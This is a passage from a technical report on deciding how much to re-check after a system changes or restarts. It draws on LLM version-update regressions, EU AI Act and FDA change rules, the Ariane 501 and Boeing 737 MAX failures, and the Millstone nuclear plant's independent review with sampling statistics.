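| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 56%, 60% | 36%, 39% | 28.0% |

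Yu and colleagues describe the last column as the share of the older model's correct grades that the newer model got wrong, but their accuracy figures fit only if it is a share of all cases. Accuracy fell by at least 20 points from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, and losing 28% of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades could explain a fall of at most 17. If the column is a share of all cases, GPT-5 Mini got wrong roughly half of the cases that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly.

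The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. With the other method, which has the model work through a set of questions about each passage, GPT-5 Mini was more accurate than GPT-4o Mini on both datasets. The shop therefore can't rely on another company's report that an update went well, because that company uses a different prompt.

These figures may overstate the practical damage, since a grade of 2 counts as wrong when the human gave a 3. Random variation is a less likely explanation, because the average scores barely changed when the researchers ran the Gemini Flash models three times on the 2019 data.

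If testers could predict which answers an update would break, they could concentrate on those. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a way to predict these failures in six updates to small open models, using six sets of multiple-choice, maths and programming questions. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 29 percentage points, but the new models got some easy-looking questions wrong that the old models had got right. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which the test counted as correct, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. In the five updates for which Sheng and Lu give counts from a set of programming problems, the old models had solved between 43 and 125 problems, and the new models failed 10 to 17 of those.

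No single warning sign worked best for every task. The new model's confidence in its answer was the best guide for multiple-choice questions. For programming and harder maths, measuring how far the two versions' outputs had diverged helped more often. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear overall gain, because the old model gets some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

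The models in that study had at most 9 billion weights and ran without a reasoning phase, so the results may not carry over to larger models. But the results suggest that a team with a new model can't yet predict which old answers it can skip re-validating.

*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes Tursio, a search application for businesses, whose prompts passed every test with GPT-4-32k. The same prompts passed 98% of the tests with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. Those are good scores for a model, but the failures still broke the company's automated release process. As with the 3% error rate at Davis-Besse, the percentage means little unless you know which tests failed.

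### How the law decides when a system has changed

Regulators face a similar problem when a company changes a product that has already passed an assessment. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, providers will have to assess such systems, for example software that screens job applicants, before putting them on the market. A system will need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

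A provider often can't tell whether a new model version affects compliance, such as with the accuracy requirement, without testing it, so deciding whether to reassess the system may require much of the reassessment. The definition also covers only changes to the system itself. It probably wouldn't apply to screening software that sat untouched for a year while the jobs and applicants changed, although the Act has separate duties to monitor systems in use.

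The FDA lets medical device manufacturers seek authorisation for some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and includes an assessment of the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

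A plan for software that looks for fractures on adults' X-rays might let the manufacturer retrain the software on more X-rays, as long as the new version still finds 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set. Extending the software to children would fall outside that plan.

Both laws depend on the company predicting its own changes, which is difficult if the model belongs to a supplier who updates it without much notice. The FDA's approach is probably easier for a restart team to copy, because it ties each permitted change to a test and a pass mark. The shop could decide in advance to accept a new model version if it breaks no more than five of the 500 old answers and none on claims above $60. After any other change to the model, the service would stay closed until somebody reviewed it.

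### Drawing a boundary when none exists

A team with no agreed system boundary can trace dependencies in two directions. It traces forwards from each change to everything that relies on it, as in change-impact analysis, and backwards from each safety function to everything that function relies on. Parts found in both traces deserve the most thorough checks, because a change could affect them and a safety function relies on them.

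The shop relies on the permission service to block excessive refunds and on R to detect them. If the team traced back only from the payment, the list would omit R again. Q appears only on the forward list and can probably wait. A part that appears only on the backward list, such as the switch that freezes payments, still needs a quick check in case it has stopped working while idle.

The team should trace the links between parts by combining a map of the code with records of what each program contacted, read and wrote before the pause. The team should list settings, prompts, certificates and data formats as separate parts. If the team can't tell whether an outside service has changed, it is safer to assume that it has.

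If the closure is still too large, the team has to stop following links somewhere. A good place to stop is a connection narrow enough to test. Bye (2026) makes a similar argument for nuclear plants in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, using the example of a machine-learning controller that keeps a tank's level steady. If engineers confine the controller to limited inputs and outputs, they can test it for that use, and separate safety systems can deal with the consequences if it fails. Bye also asks which criteria would show that a system is confined, and whether it might have hidden links.

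A team can check a boundary by trying to cross it. If the permission service is supposed to limit the model to refunds of $100, the team can submit one for $101. If network rules should keep a model's tools away from outside systems, an engineer can try to reach one from the machine where the tools run. An attempt that gets through shows that the boundary on the diagram isn't enforced, but a blocked attempt doesn't rule out other ways across. A model that can run programs and search the web has many possible ways across, so its boundary needs far more of these attempts than that of a model that can only approve or refuse a refund.

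Inside the boundary, the team should treat the model, its prompt, its settings and the data it retrieves as a single part. If any of them changes, the team should rerun the whole test set for that part and count the broken answers separately from the fixed ones. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning the model to a fixed version where the supplier allows it, and running the tests after even a minor update. It also suggests keeping a few "canary" cases that reveal a shift in the model's usual behaviour, and monitoring the live service, which can catch changes the tests missed.

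Finally, the team should write down every link it decided not to follow, and why. "R only reads the table" is not a sufficient reason, because R may still depend on what the table contains.

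## Assumptions and shared functions that cross system boundaries

A map of links can show that one program reads another's output, but not which values the receiving program can handle. The map also tends to leave out people, although many safety functions depend on someone noticing an alarm and responding. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up because its software relied on an assumption that no longer held. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a computer responded to a faulty sensor reading and left the pilots struggling to control the aircraft. Nobody had assessed that whole sequence, from the sensor to the pilots' response.

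### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5, flight 501, broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains why it broke up.

The rocket had two guidance units with identical hardware and software, almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. Each measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One sent its data to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles, and the other ran as a backup.

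Before lift-off, each unit ran an alignment function that worked out which way was down and which way was north. The calculation makes sense only while the rocket is standing still. On Ariane 4, engineers let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode so that the countdown could resume after a late hold without a fresh alignment, which would have taken 45 minutes or more, long enough to miss a short launch window. This proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need the function, but the engineers kept it, so it ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

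One step converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format that can't hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number went over the limit. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The nozzles swung hard to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke apart.

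Suppose, for illustration, that the number had never gone above 10,000 on Ariane 4. An engineer could have reported a threefold margin, and years of flights would have supported the claim. If the number rises in proportion to horizontal velocity, it reaches 50,000 on Ariane 5, which is over the limit. The margin depended on the old rocket's flight path, so comparing two versions of the code would not have revealed the problem. Change-impact analysis would have helped only if someone had listed the new flight path as a change.

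The engineers had looked for this type of error and found seven variables that could overflow. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, believing that physical limits or a large margin would keep the values low. The board found no evidence that they had checked this belief against trajectory data, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. The code did not record the reasoning, so an outside reviewer was unlikely to find it.

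Shutting down made sense for a random hardware fault, because a healthy backup could take over. The backup could not help with this common-cause failure, because an overflow that stops one unit also stops an identical unit with the same input. The board criticised the programme for treating software as correct until somebody showed it to be faulty, and recommended the opposite.

### Why the simulations missed the fault

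Engineers had run many closed-loop simulations, in which steering commands change the simulated flight and the new motion feeds back into the guidance. Much of the equipment was real, but software models stood in for the guidance units. The project had originally planned to include the real units and feed them artificial sensor signals. It dropped that plan in 1992 for four reasons:

- The project considered the units fully qualified by their own tests.
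- The test electronics could not produce signals precise enough to check the navigation.
- Engineers could simulate failures inside a unit only by using a model.
- The units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the test facility in steps of 6, which complicated the connection.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought the project should have sacrificed some precision to test the whole system. That seems right, because a model of a guidance unit contains only the behaviour its developers thought to include. The model was therefore unlikely to reproduce an overflow that nobody expected, but a real unit fed less precise signals could have done so.

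The belief that the units were already qualified also left a gap in testing. The supplier had tested them rigorously for environmental conditions, but never with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, which were not in the specification, and the simulation team relied on the supplier's tests. After the accident, engineers ran the guidance software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure, so a ground test would very probably have found it. The European Space Agency acknowledged that the tests had not been representative enough (ESA (1996)).

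### What the board required before the next flight

The inquiry board made 14 recommendations and wanted most of the corrective measures in place before the next launch. The first, in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, was to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off. A narrow review could have stopped there, because that change alone would have prevented the same failure from recurring.

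To find similar faults, the board told the programme to review all flight software, including software inside individual pieces of equipment, and to identify every implicit assumption about the values the equipment supplied. Engineers had to check those assumptions against the restrictions on the equipment's use and verify the range of values each variable could take. They also had to add trajectory data to the specifications, re-examine the test coverage of existing equipment and, before any mission, run complete simulations with as much real equipment as feasible. They had to give the documents that justified design decisions the same attention as the code.

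These recommendations covered a lot of software, but the board did not review the whole launcher. The cause supports that choice, because a bad assumption could exist wherever engineers had reused software, but the overflow gave no new reason to doubt the fuel tanks. Furniss reported in Flight International that the measures could cost up to $320 million, nearly 5% of the $7 billion programme, and delay the next flight well into 1997.

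### MCAS and the 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration cleared it to return to service in November 2020 and published a summary of its review (FAA 2020).

The MAX has larger engines than the previous model, the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. When the nose is high relative to the oncoming air, as it is near a stall, the engines make the pilot's control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, which makes the column feel heavier. A full movement at low speed is 2.5 degrees and takes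 about nine seconds.

The original MCAS used one sensor to measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in ordinary flight. Pilots could correct this with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS pushed again five seconds after they released it. Each push moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. After several pushes, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

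### What the international review found

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examines how the FAA originally approved the flight control system. The FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to carry out the review. Its purpose was not to inform the FAA's decision on the return to service, but the findings help explain why a narrow fix would have been risky.

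Boeing had not assessed MCAS as a single function. It had spread the description and safety analyses across several documents, many of them revisions of 737 NG documents. The team also found that Boeing's safety assessment did not reflect later design changes. Boeing first intended MCAS for high-speed turns, and the assessment covered Revision C of the software's requirements. During flight tests, Boeing added low-speed values in Revision D. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E, but Boeing had never updated the assessment because it considered high speed the critical case.

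Boeing also missed a change because it focused on the worst case. It had analysed a combined failure in which one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. That combination already had the highest rating, catastrophic, so Boeing did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. Nobody looked again at the less severe failures, although MCAS had made false readings from a single sensor far more dangerous.

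Boeing also assumed that pilots would correct the stabiliser after each push, so repeated pushes would be no worse than one. The analysis did not adequately account for what else the pilots would face. A false angle-of-attack reading can set off several warnings at once, including a stick shaker that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Boeing kept its assumptions about pilots in separate documents from the system requirements and had no obvious process for checking that they still held.

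A good dependency map would have linked the sensor to the computer and the computer to the stabiliser. It would probably have left out the pilots, even though the design's safety depended on how quickly they understood the problem. Like the Therac-25's reused routines, MCAS seemed familiar, because Boeing had used a version on a military tanker.

Certification rules allowed Boeing not to assess parts of the aircraft that a change did not affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, and that it worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover their combined effects or the interaction with pilots. This is strong evidence against relying only on a list of changes, because people can follow the procedure correctly and still misjudge what a change affects.

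### How the work widened from MCAS

After the Indonesian crash, the FAA first responded by giving crews a procedure for recognising the problem and switching off the motor that moves the stabiliser. The crew on the crashed aircraft's previous flight had done this and landed safely, and the FAA concluded that an average crew could cope. One success is very weak evidence, because by the 95% standard used earlier for the refund cases, it is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%. The Ethiopian crash followed about four months later.

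Boeing's early work on the software concentrated on when MCAS should activate and reset. As testing continued, the FAA also examined the larger system that contains MCAS, and then everything else that could move the stabiliser or help a crew respond.

| Area | What reviewers found | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS | One false sensor could push the nose down repeatedly | It compares two sensors, acts once per event and has a limit on its total effect |
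| Flight control computers | A very rare fault could move the stabiliser and require a quick response from the pilots | Each computer can detect and stop the other's false commands |
| Alerts | A warning that the sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge | The warning works on every aircraft |
| Wiring | Some stabiliser wires ran too close together | Boeing separated or rerouted them |
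| Checklists and training | Crews in both accidents could not manage the stabiliser and the other effects of the false reading | Boeing revised or added eight procedures, and pilots had to complete new training |
| Maintenance | Nobody had noticed that a replacement sensor on the Indonesian aircraft was wrongly calibrated | The repair manual includes a final independent check |

Boeing and the FAA found the computer fault when they analysed MCAS together with the systems around it, and the wiring problem when they reviewed the whole stabiliser control system against a rule from 2007. Neither problem caused the crashes, but both discoveries support tracing a function beyond the original fault into the surrounding systems, although the FAA considered the computer fault extremely unlikely.

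The repairs also needed checking. During test flights of the new software, a warning light came on because the two flight control computers were using slightly different data, and Boeing had to revise the software again. Boeing also added some autopilot improvements unrelated to the accidents. They may well have been worthwhile, but a restart team should be wary of optional changes because each one gives it more to re-validate.

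Besides the design changes, the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists a sensor test and a readiness flight for each aircraft before it returned to service. Even if the design is sound, a particular aircraft's sensor may be out of calibration, especially after long storage.

### The broader European review

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did its own review, which its director said "began with the MCAS but went far beyond" (EASA (2020)). Wings Magazine reported that EASA set four conditions for the aircraft's return: completion of this wider review, a sufficient understanding of the accidents, mandatory design changes and adequate pilot training.

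EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) describes how EASA examined the whole flight control system and the functions connected to it, including the displays, alerts, autopilot and air sensors. EASA was checking whether problems like those in the stabiliser controls existed elsewhere, which makes this an extent-of-condition review. It re-examined the hazard assessments for six systems and extended the search for badly separated wires to the spoilers, panels on the wings that help control the aircraft.

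The six assessments revealed no potentially unsafe condition, though EASA had serious doubts about how Boeing had prepared them. The spoiler wiring was acceptable. EASA's pilots tried some of Boeing's failure scenarios in a simulator, and the results did not always match Boeing's documents.

The clearest safety results concerned untested assumptions. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise certain autopilot problems within half a second. EASA did not think the evidence justified this, so it used one second when setting the minimum height for using the autopilot. EASA also banned a type of high-precision approach because Boeing had not properly tested how sensor failures would affect it, and EASA's own tests did not fully support allowing it.

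In the end, EASA and the FAA required the same physical and software changes. EASA said its requirements differed from the FAA's mainly in restricting high-precision landings and explicitly allowing crews to silence a stick shaker that had gone off by mistake.

The review took about 20 experts some 20 months, though they spent only part of that time on the wider search. That search found little, but EASA could not have known this beforehand. EASA also concluded that the weaknesses in Boeing's methods were not confined to MCAS. Boeing had used those methods across the aircraft, so there was good reason to look at other systems.

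### Finding what the map leaves out

A restart team can begin by listing what each part assumes about its inputs, including their range, units, format and timing. The team then compares those assumptions with the values it expects after the restart. In the shop's refund service, the line "amounts are in cents" would have shown that R, the monitoring program, could not handle the library's switch to dollars.

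An AI model's assumptions are harder to list because nobody wrote most of them down. The team can compare recent inputs with the test cases by length, language, product type and similar features. Suppose the refund service passes only the first 2,000 words of each message to the model, and no message before the pause was longer than 600 words. During the pause, the shop adds a web form that puts the customer's entire order history ahead of the request. The old test cases would all still pass, even though the service now cuts off some requests and the model answers without seeing them.

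The team also has to decide what should happen when an assumption fails. The Ariane units detected the overflow and shut down, which was the worst response available. The board recommended that such units keep sending their best estimates. MCAS can be shut off, because EASA's flight tests confirmed that the 737 MAX can fly and land safely without it. The new software therefore disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if the two sensors disagree by more than 5.5 degrees for long enough. The refund service can also stop safely, since a late refund is usually less harmful than thousands of dollars in false ones.

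Next, the team should follow each safety function from the first measurement to the last human action. For the shop, that means tracing a suspicious refund through the table, the monitoring program and the alert to the employee who freezes payments. The drill should include everything else that the same fault would set off. With one alert on the screen, an employee might freeze payments in 30 minutes, within the shop's 50-minute limit. If the fault also triggers alerts about stock and logins, she might need 70 minutes and miss the limit, which a drill with only one alert would not show.

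If somebody calls a part "already qualified", the team should ask which version passed, under what conditions and for what use. The Ariane units had passed tests that left out the new trajectory, and the MCAS assessment covered an earlier revision. If the version, conditions and use match, the old evidence may be good enough. Otherwise, the team needs to test what differs.

### When to stop

These checks could end up covering the whole system, because every part makes assumptions and many of an aircraft's functions depend on the same two pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team wanted manufacturers to evaluate every change from the perspective of the whole aircraft, and to assess changes with larger effects in more depth. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't include a rule for when to stop checking.

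EASA used a more practical dividing line. It required anything that made the aircraft unsafe to be dealt with before the return to service, either by a fix or by restrictions on how airlines could fly. It let Boeing leave other work until later, such as a full study of how pilots respond to the alerts.

A restart team could make this a rule by applying the earlier worst-failure ranking to each assumption and function, with an agreed limit on harm. A protection that keeps harm within the limit counts only if the team has tested it and it doesn't rely on the same assumption. The identical Ariane backup would not count, nor would a pilot's response that nobody had tested with all the alarms sounding. If a valid protection exists, the team records the item and sets a date to check it later. If not, the team checks the item before restart or restricts the operation so that the item no longer matters.

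Suppose the shop lists 40 assumptions and each takes half a day to test, for a total of 20 working days. The team finds that only eight, if false, could cost the shop more than its $5,000 limit before a tested protection stopped the loss. It tests those eight in four days and leaves the other 32 until after the restart. If one in 20 of those is false, the service reopens with one or two false assumptions, and the shop has to be willing to accept that.

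Restrictions also have drawbacks. European airlines, for example, temporarily lost the use of some high-precision approaches. Deferred work can also be delayed further once the pressure to restart has gone. EASA gave Boeing 12 months for the study of alerts but tied several other improvements to the approval of a later model, the 737-10, which is a weaker deadline because it changes with Boeing's schedule.

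The rule is most likely to fail if the team underestimates the harm, as Boeing did when it judged repeated MCAS activations to be no worse than a single one. Someone outside the team should therefore re-rate a sample of the deferred items before the restart.

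## Independent review of the chosen scope

An outside reviewer can check whether a restart team tested its chosen items properly or whether it chose the right items. The shop in the last example tested eight assumptions and deferred 32. A reviewer could repeat all eight tests, get the same results, and still not learn that one of the deferred assumptions should have been tested first. The NRC's oversight panel at Davis-Besse was reviewing the choice of items when it asked about systems that FirstEnergy had left off its list.

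Unit 3 of the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, which shut down in 1996 and restarted in 1998, had both kinds of review. Callan (1998) described them in detail to the NRC's commissioners, who had to vote on the restart, in *Remaining Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 3*.

### Why Millstone needed an outside review

The trouble began at unit 1 in late 1995, when the NRC found that the owner, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, was refuelling the reactor and cooling its used fuel in ways that didn't match the plant's safety report. In its own investigation, the company described a breakdown in configuration management and warned that unit 3 might have the same problem.

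On 30 March 1996, the company shut unit 3 because some valves in a backup cooling system did not meet NRC requirements. It then found that the stress calculations for pipes in another safety system had not properly allowed for the temperatures the pipes might reach. Both faults had existed since the reactor first ran, so a list of recent changes would not have included them.

In response, the company checked the design of all 88 systems it had classed as safety-related, risk-significant or both. The work took about 700,000 hours and led to 223 modifications and 195 procedure changes.

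In August 1996, the NRC ordered the company to hire an outside firm to verify this work before any of Millstone's three reactors restarted, because the company had a history of missing problems and correcting them too narrowly. The company hired the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy for unit 3.

### What each reviewer covered

In January 1997, the NRC set out its plan for the outside review in *Millstone Restart Review Process* (Taylor, 1997). The finished review had three parts, and the NRC added its own inspections.

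| Reviewer | What it covered | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The design of all 88 systems | About 700,000 |
| Sargent & Lundy, part 1 | 15 systems in depth, with their connections to 51 others | About 160,000 for all three parts |
| Sargent & Lundy, part 2 | The most important design values of 22 systems that limit accidents | |
| Sargent & Lundy, part 3 | 11 processes for changing the plant or its documents, with about 300 past changes | |
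| NRC | Samples of the work above, and one system outside the 15 | About 12,000 |

For each of the 15 systems, Sargent & Lundy checked the original design, every modification since the plant received its licence, and the procedures for running, maintaining and testing the system. Its engineers also walked through the plant to compare the equipment with the drawings.

In the second part, they started from the accidents analysed in the plant's safety report. If the analysis assumed that a pump would deliver a certain flow, they looked for a test or calculation showing that it could. Some of the 22 systems were also among the 15.

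In the third part, Sargent & Lundy looked at how errors could get into the plant, for example when somebody altered a drawing or replaced a component. Most of the past changes it reviewed came from systems outside the 15, so the review covered more systems.

Each of the 15 systems also needed a boundary. Sargent & Lundy followed pipes to the first isolation valve in the neighbouring system and the first support beyond it. If a signal reached one of the 15 systems through another system, the reviewers assumed that the other system worked. They also accepted the owner's figures for the electricity that equipment outside the 15 systems would draw. These limits were sensible and readers could see where they were, but even a very thorough review could miss a fault beyond them.

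### Who chose the systems

The NRC chose the systems and set their boundaries. It defined a system by its function, so it treated two water-spray systems and the tank that supplies them as one. The plan called for at least four systems, and the NRC's final four groups contained 15 systems by the owner's count.

NRC staff picked the first two groups, giving most weight to risk significance. They also considered how complex each system was, how often the owner had modified it, its past problems and whether inspectors had looked at it recently.

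The other two groups, containing 11 systems, came from the Connecticut Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (NEAC), which advises the state on its nuclear plants. The NRC gave NEAC a list of nine groups, and members of the public drew two at random at a meeting on 17 July 1997. The company had told the NRC that same day that it had finished looking for problems, so it could not have known to take extra care with those two groups. The random draw was probably the cheapest safeguard in the programme, and any restart team could copy it.

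All of this tested the owner's work on the 88 systems but could not show whether 88 was the right number. The NRC had examined that question separately in November 1996, when it inspected the company's list of systems and found several problems. A later inspection exposed another gap, and the company acknowledged that its review had left out the administrative requirements in one chapter of the plant's operating rules, including a programme to limit leaks of radioactive water outside the containment building. Re-checking the listed systems, however thoroughly, might not have revealed this omission.

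### Keeping the reviewers independent

Members of the public objected that the company had selected and was paying a firm that earned much of its income from the nuclear industry. The NRC did not change who paid, but it added several protections:

- It confirmed that Sargent & Lundy, including its retirement plan, did not directly own shares in the plant's owners.
- It interviewed every reviewer to check for financial ties to the owners or the reactor's designers, and for earlier work on unit 3.
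- The firm could not seek other work from the company's parent until 12 months after the review ended.
- Most communication between reviewers and the company had to be in writing, and the NRC monitored every contact that wasn't purely administrative.
- Sargent & Lundy sent each finding to the NRC and the company at the same time, and put it online two business days later.

The last of these is especially useful because it gives the company no time to privately persuade the reviewers to drop a finding. The NRC did allow one exception on earlier work, concerning how equipment not designed for earthquakes could affect safety systems that were.

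NEAC monitored the review through inspections, meetings and telephone calls. It says it also adopted a policy of leaving the word "Independent" out of the programme's official name.

### When a finding should widen the scope

If reviewers find a serious fault in a sample, the rest of the plant looks less safe too, and somebody has to decide how much more to check. The NRC gave each confirmed finding one of four levels and published its likely response to each level.

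| Level | What the reviewers found | Probable response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system does not match its approved design and could not do its job | Add one or more systems to the review |
| 2 | One of the system's duplicate sets of equipment does not match the design and could not do its job | Look for similar faults in other systems |
| 3 | The system does not match its approved design but could still do its job | Look in other systems if the owner's corrections are ineffective, or if several findings form a trend that the owner has not dealt with |
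| 4 | There is a minor error, but the system matches its approved design | Widen the review only if a trend raises doubts about the approved design and the owner has not corrected it |

A letter from the NRC required reviewers to assign each finding a preliminary level from readily available information and briefly explain their choice. This let the NRC challenge those choices. The NRC told Sargent & Lundy to reconsider the levels of several early findings and to reissue some that the firm had dismissed as editorial errors.

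The public had asked for automatic triggers that would always widen the review after a given finding. The NRC refused because it thought detailed design reviews were too complicated for such triggers. That reasoning is fair for the less serious levels, where 50 spelling mistakes may matter less than one wrong temperature. It is weaker for levels 1 and 2, which both mean that safety equipment could not do its job. The word "probably" allows a tight schedule to affect the decision. A better rule would widen the scope automatically at those two levels unless the regulator published a reason not to.

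The NRC also sent the company these responses late, in January 1998, eight months after Sargent & Lundy had started. By then the NRC had been reading the findings for months, which makes it harder to show that the findings did not influence the rule.

### What the reviewers found

Sargent & Lundy issued 1,100 preliminary reports and withdrew 126 of them as invalid. By 21 May 1998, it had no findings at level 1 or 2, 18 at level 3 and 580 at level 4. The level 3 findings included a calculation about fragments from a broken fan blade and cables whose routes did not match the specification. About 40% of the minor errors were in calculations, so the NRC told the company to improve its checking but let it do so after the restart.

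Under the 1997 plan, the NRC could suspend, widen or repeat the review in response to a "defect", and every level 3 finding met the plan's definition of one. The NRC did none of these, because it judged that the company had corrected the faults and looked for similar ones elsewhere. The count later rose to 22, according to *Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 2* (Travers, 1999).

The NRC's own inspections were small, but its inspectors found a problem that the owner had missed when reviewing the same systems. Six inspectors examined the charging system, which pumps water into the reactor and was not one of Sargent & Lundy's 15. They realised that air trapped in some dry pipes could reach the charging and safety injection pumps and might stop them from working.

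The company then had six people spend eight weeks looking for similar problems in about 25 systems that would start after a small leak from the reactor's cooling circuit. They wrote 14 new problem reports, 12 of which the company had to close before restart. The NRC later accepted that the trapped air would not have stopped the pumps from doing their job. It also treated the extra search as equivalent to widening Sargent & Lundy's scope. The search was broad enough to justify that, but it was less independent than a review by Sargent & Lundy because the people who did it worked for the company.

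Callan lists 28 NRC findings equivalent to level 3, while Sargent & Lundy had 18 from over 13 times as many hours. Nine of the 28 came from that one inspection outside the sample, and only three came from an inspection of systems that Sargent & Lundy had covered. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the inspection outside the sample took place months earlier, when the company had corrected less, and the NRC counted failures to follow procedures, which Sargent & Lundy was less likely to see. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that the other 73 systems had as few problems as the 15 in the sample.

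Even an in-depth review could miss a serious problem. During the shutdown, the company fitted devices to reduce the pump flow in one of the spray systems, which was among the 15. Sargent & Lundy relied on another firm's analysis of the change and knew that the company planned to test it. In the tests, the flow tore loose the metal liners of nearby pipe joints and carried pieces downstream. The company replaced the joints and checked about 195 other modifications for the same causes.

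The commissioners approved the restart on 15 June 1998, subject to some final checks, and the reactor started up on 30 June. NRC records show that its inspectors had verified the company's corrections in several phases.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose K of the plant's N systems have a serious flaw, and reviewers choose n systems at random and find every flaw in them. The probability that they choose none of the flawed systems is

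P = C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the hypergeometric formula, which applies when reviewers don't put a system back after choosing it. For Millstone, N is 88 and n is 15.

| Seriously flawed systems among the 88 | Chance that 15 random picks miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 14 | 5.7% |
| 15 | 4.6% |

If ten systems had been seriously flawed, a random sample of 15 would have missed all ten about one time in seven. Finding no seriously flawed systems in the sample rules out, at 95% confidence, that there were 15 or more, but not that there were 14, which is about one system in six.

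The reviewers may also miss a flaw in a system they do examine. If they recognise a flawed system only 80% of the time, the chance that they find none of ten flawed systems rises from 14% to 22%.

The NRC considered a statistical sample and rejected it. Taylor calculated that reviewers would need to examine 59 systems to be 95% sure that 95% of the plant's systems had no defects, and thought this much work was unjustifiable. That figure assumes a very large population (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%). For a plant with only 88 systems, the hypergeometric formula gives 39. Even so, if Sargent & Lundy had spent all its time on the 15 systems, it would have averaged about 10,700 hours on each, and 39 systems at that rate would take more than 400,000 hours. The NRC's decision was reasonable, though the choice was closer than the figure of 59 suggested.

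Spending more hours on each system does not solve this problem. At Millstone's unit 2, another firm, Parsons, spent about 223,500 hours and examined 11 of 63 systems in depth, as Travers reported. It also found nothing at level 1 or 2. If the 11 systems had been a random sample, that result would rule out only 14 or more flawed systems out of 63. That is a larger share than at unit 3, even though the review took 40% more hours. Parsons confirmed 75 findings at level 3, more than were confirmed at unit 3. The NRC attributed the difference partly to the reactor's age, because its original design documents were less clear, and again decided not to widen the outside review.

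### What changes when the sample is not random

Only two of unit 3's four groups were chosen at random, so the percentages above don't strictly apply. The NRC's other objection to statistics was that the systems were too different. One system might start a single generator, while another distributed power through much of the plant.

A sample chosen by judgement can be better or worse than a random one at finding flawed systems. Suppose again that ten systems are flawed. If each pick is twice as likely to be a given flawed system as a given sound one, the chance of missing all ten falls from 14% to about 2%. If it is half as likely, the chance rises to 36%.

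The NRC's criteria probably skewed its selection both toward and away from systems with errors. Systems with many modifications and past problems are more likely to contain errors. Systems with high risk significance may contain fewer, because engineers have paid them more attention. Choosing these systems is still sensible, since a flaw there would do more harm, but reviewers learn less from them about how many flaws other systems contain.

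The 15 systems also came in groups. Eight belonged to the group around the emergency diesel generators, and the same engineers may have designed or reviewed several of them. If a flaw tends to affect a whole group, the sample is closer to four independent picks than to 15. Only two groups were drawn at random, from NEAC's nine. If three of the nine had been flawed, such a draw would have missed all three 42% of the time.

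A good counterargument is that the NRC was testing the owner's review rather than the systems. The owner had used the same methods on all 88 systems, so careless work should have been visible almost anywhere. Sargent & Lundy examined about 1,500 calculations, and none of its findings about them affected a system's ability to work. By the 3/n rule used earlier for the refund cases, the rate of serious errors in similar calculations is probably below 0.2%. This reasoning is fairly strong for calculations but weaker for a fault like the trapped air, which depended on how several systems worked together and which the owner's methods had missed.

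Callan thought it reasonable to assume that the other systems contained similar faults, and argued that these too would be of low significance. The evidence supports this as an engineering judgement, but the sample alone does not prove it.

### Readiness reviews at the Department of Energy

DOE decides breadth and depth separately. Its readiness reviews fall under Order 425.1, which also sets the core requirements described earlier. A restart can require a review after a long shutdown, major changes to the facility, or a stoppage DOE ordered for safety reasons. The most serious cases get a full operational readiness review, and the others get a smaller assessment.

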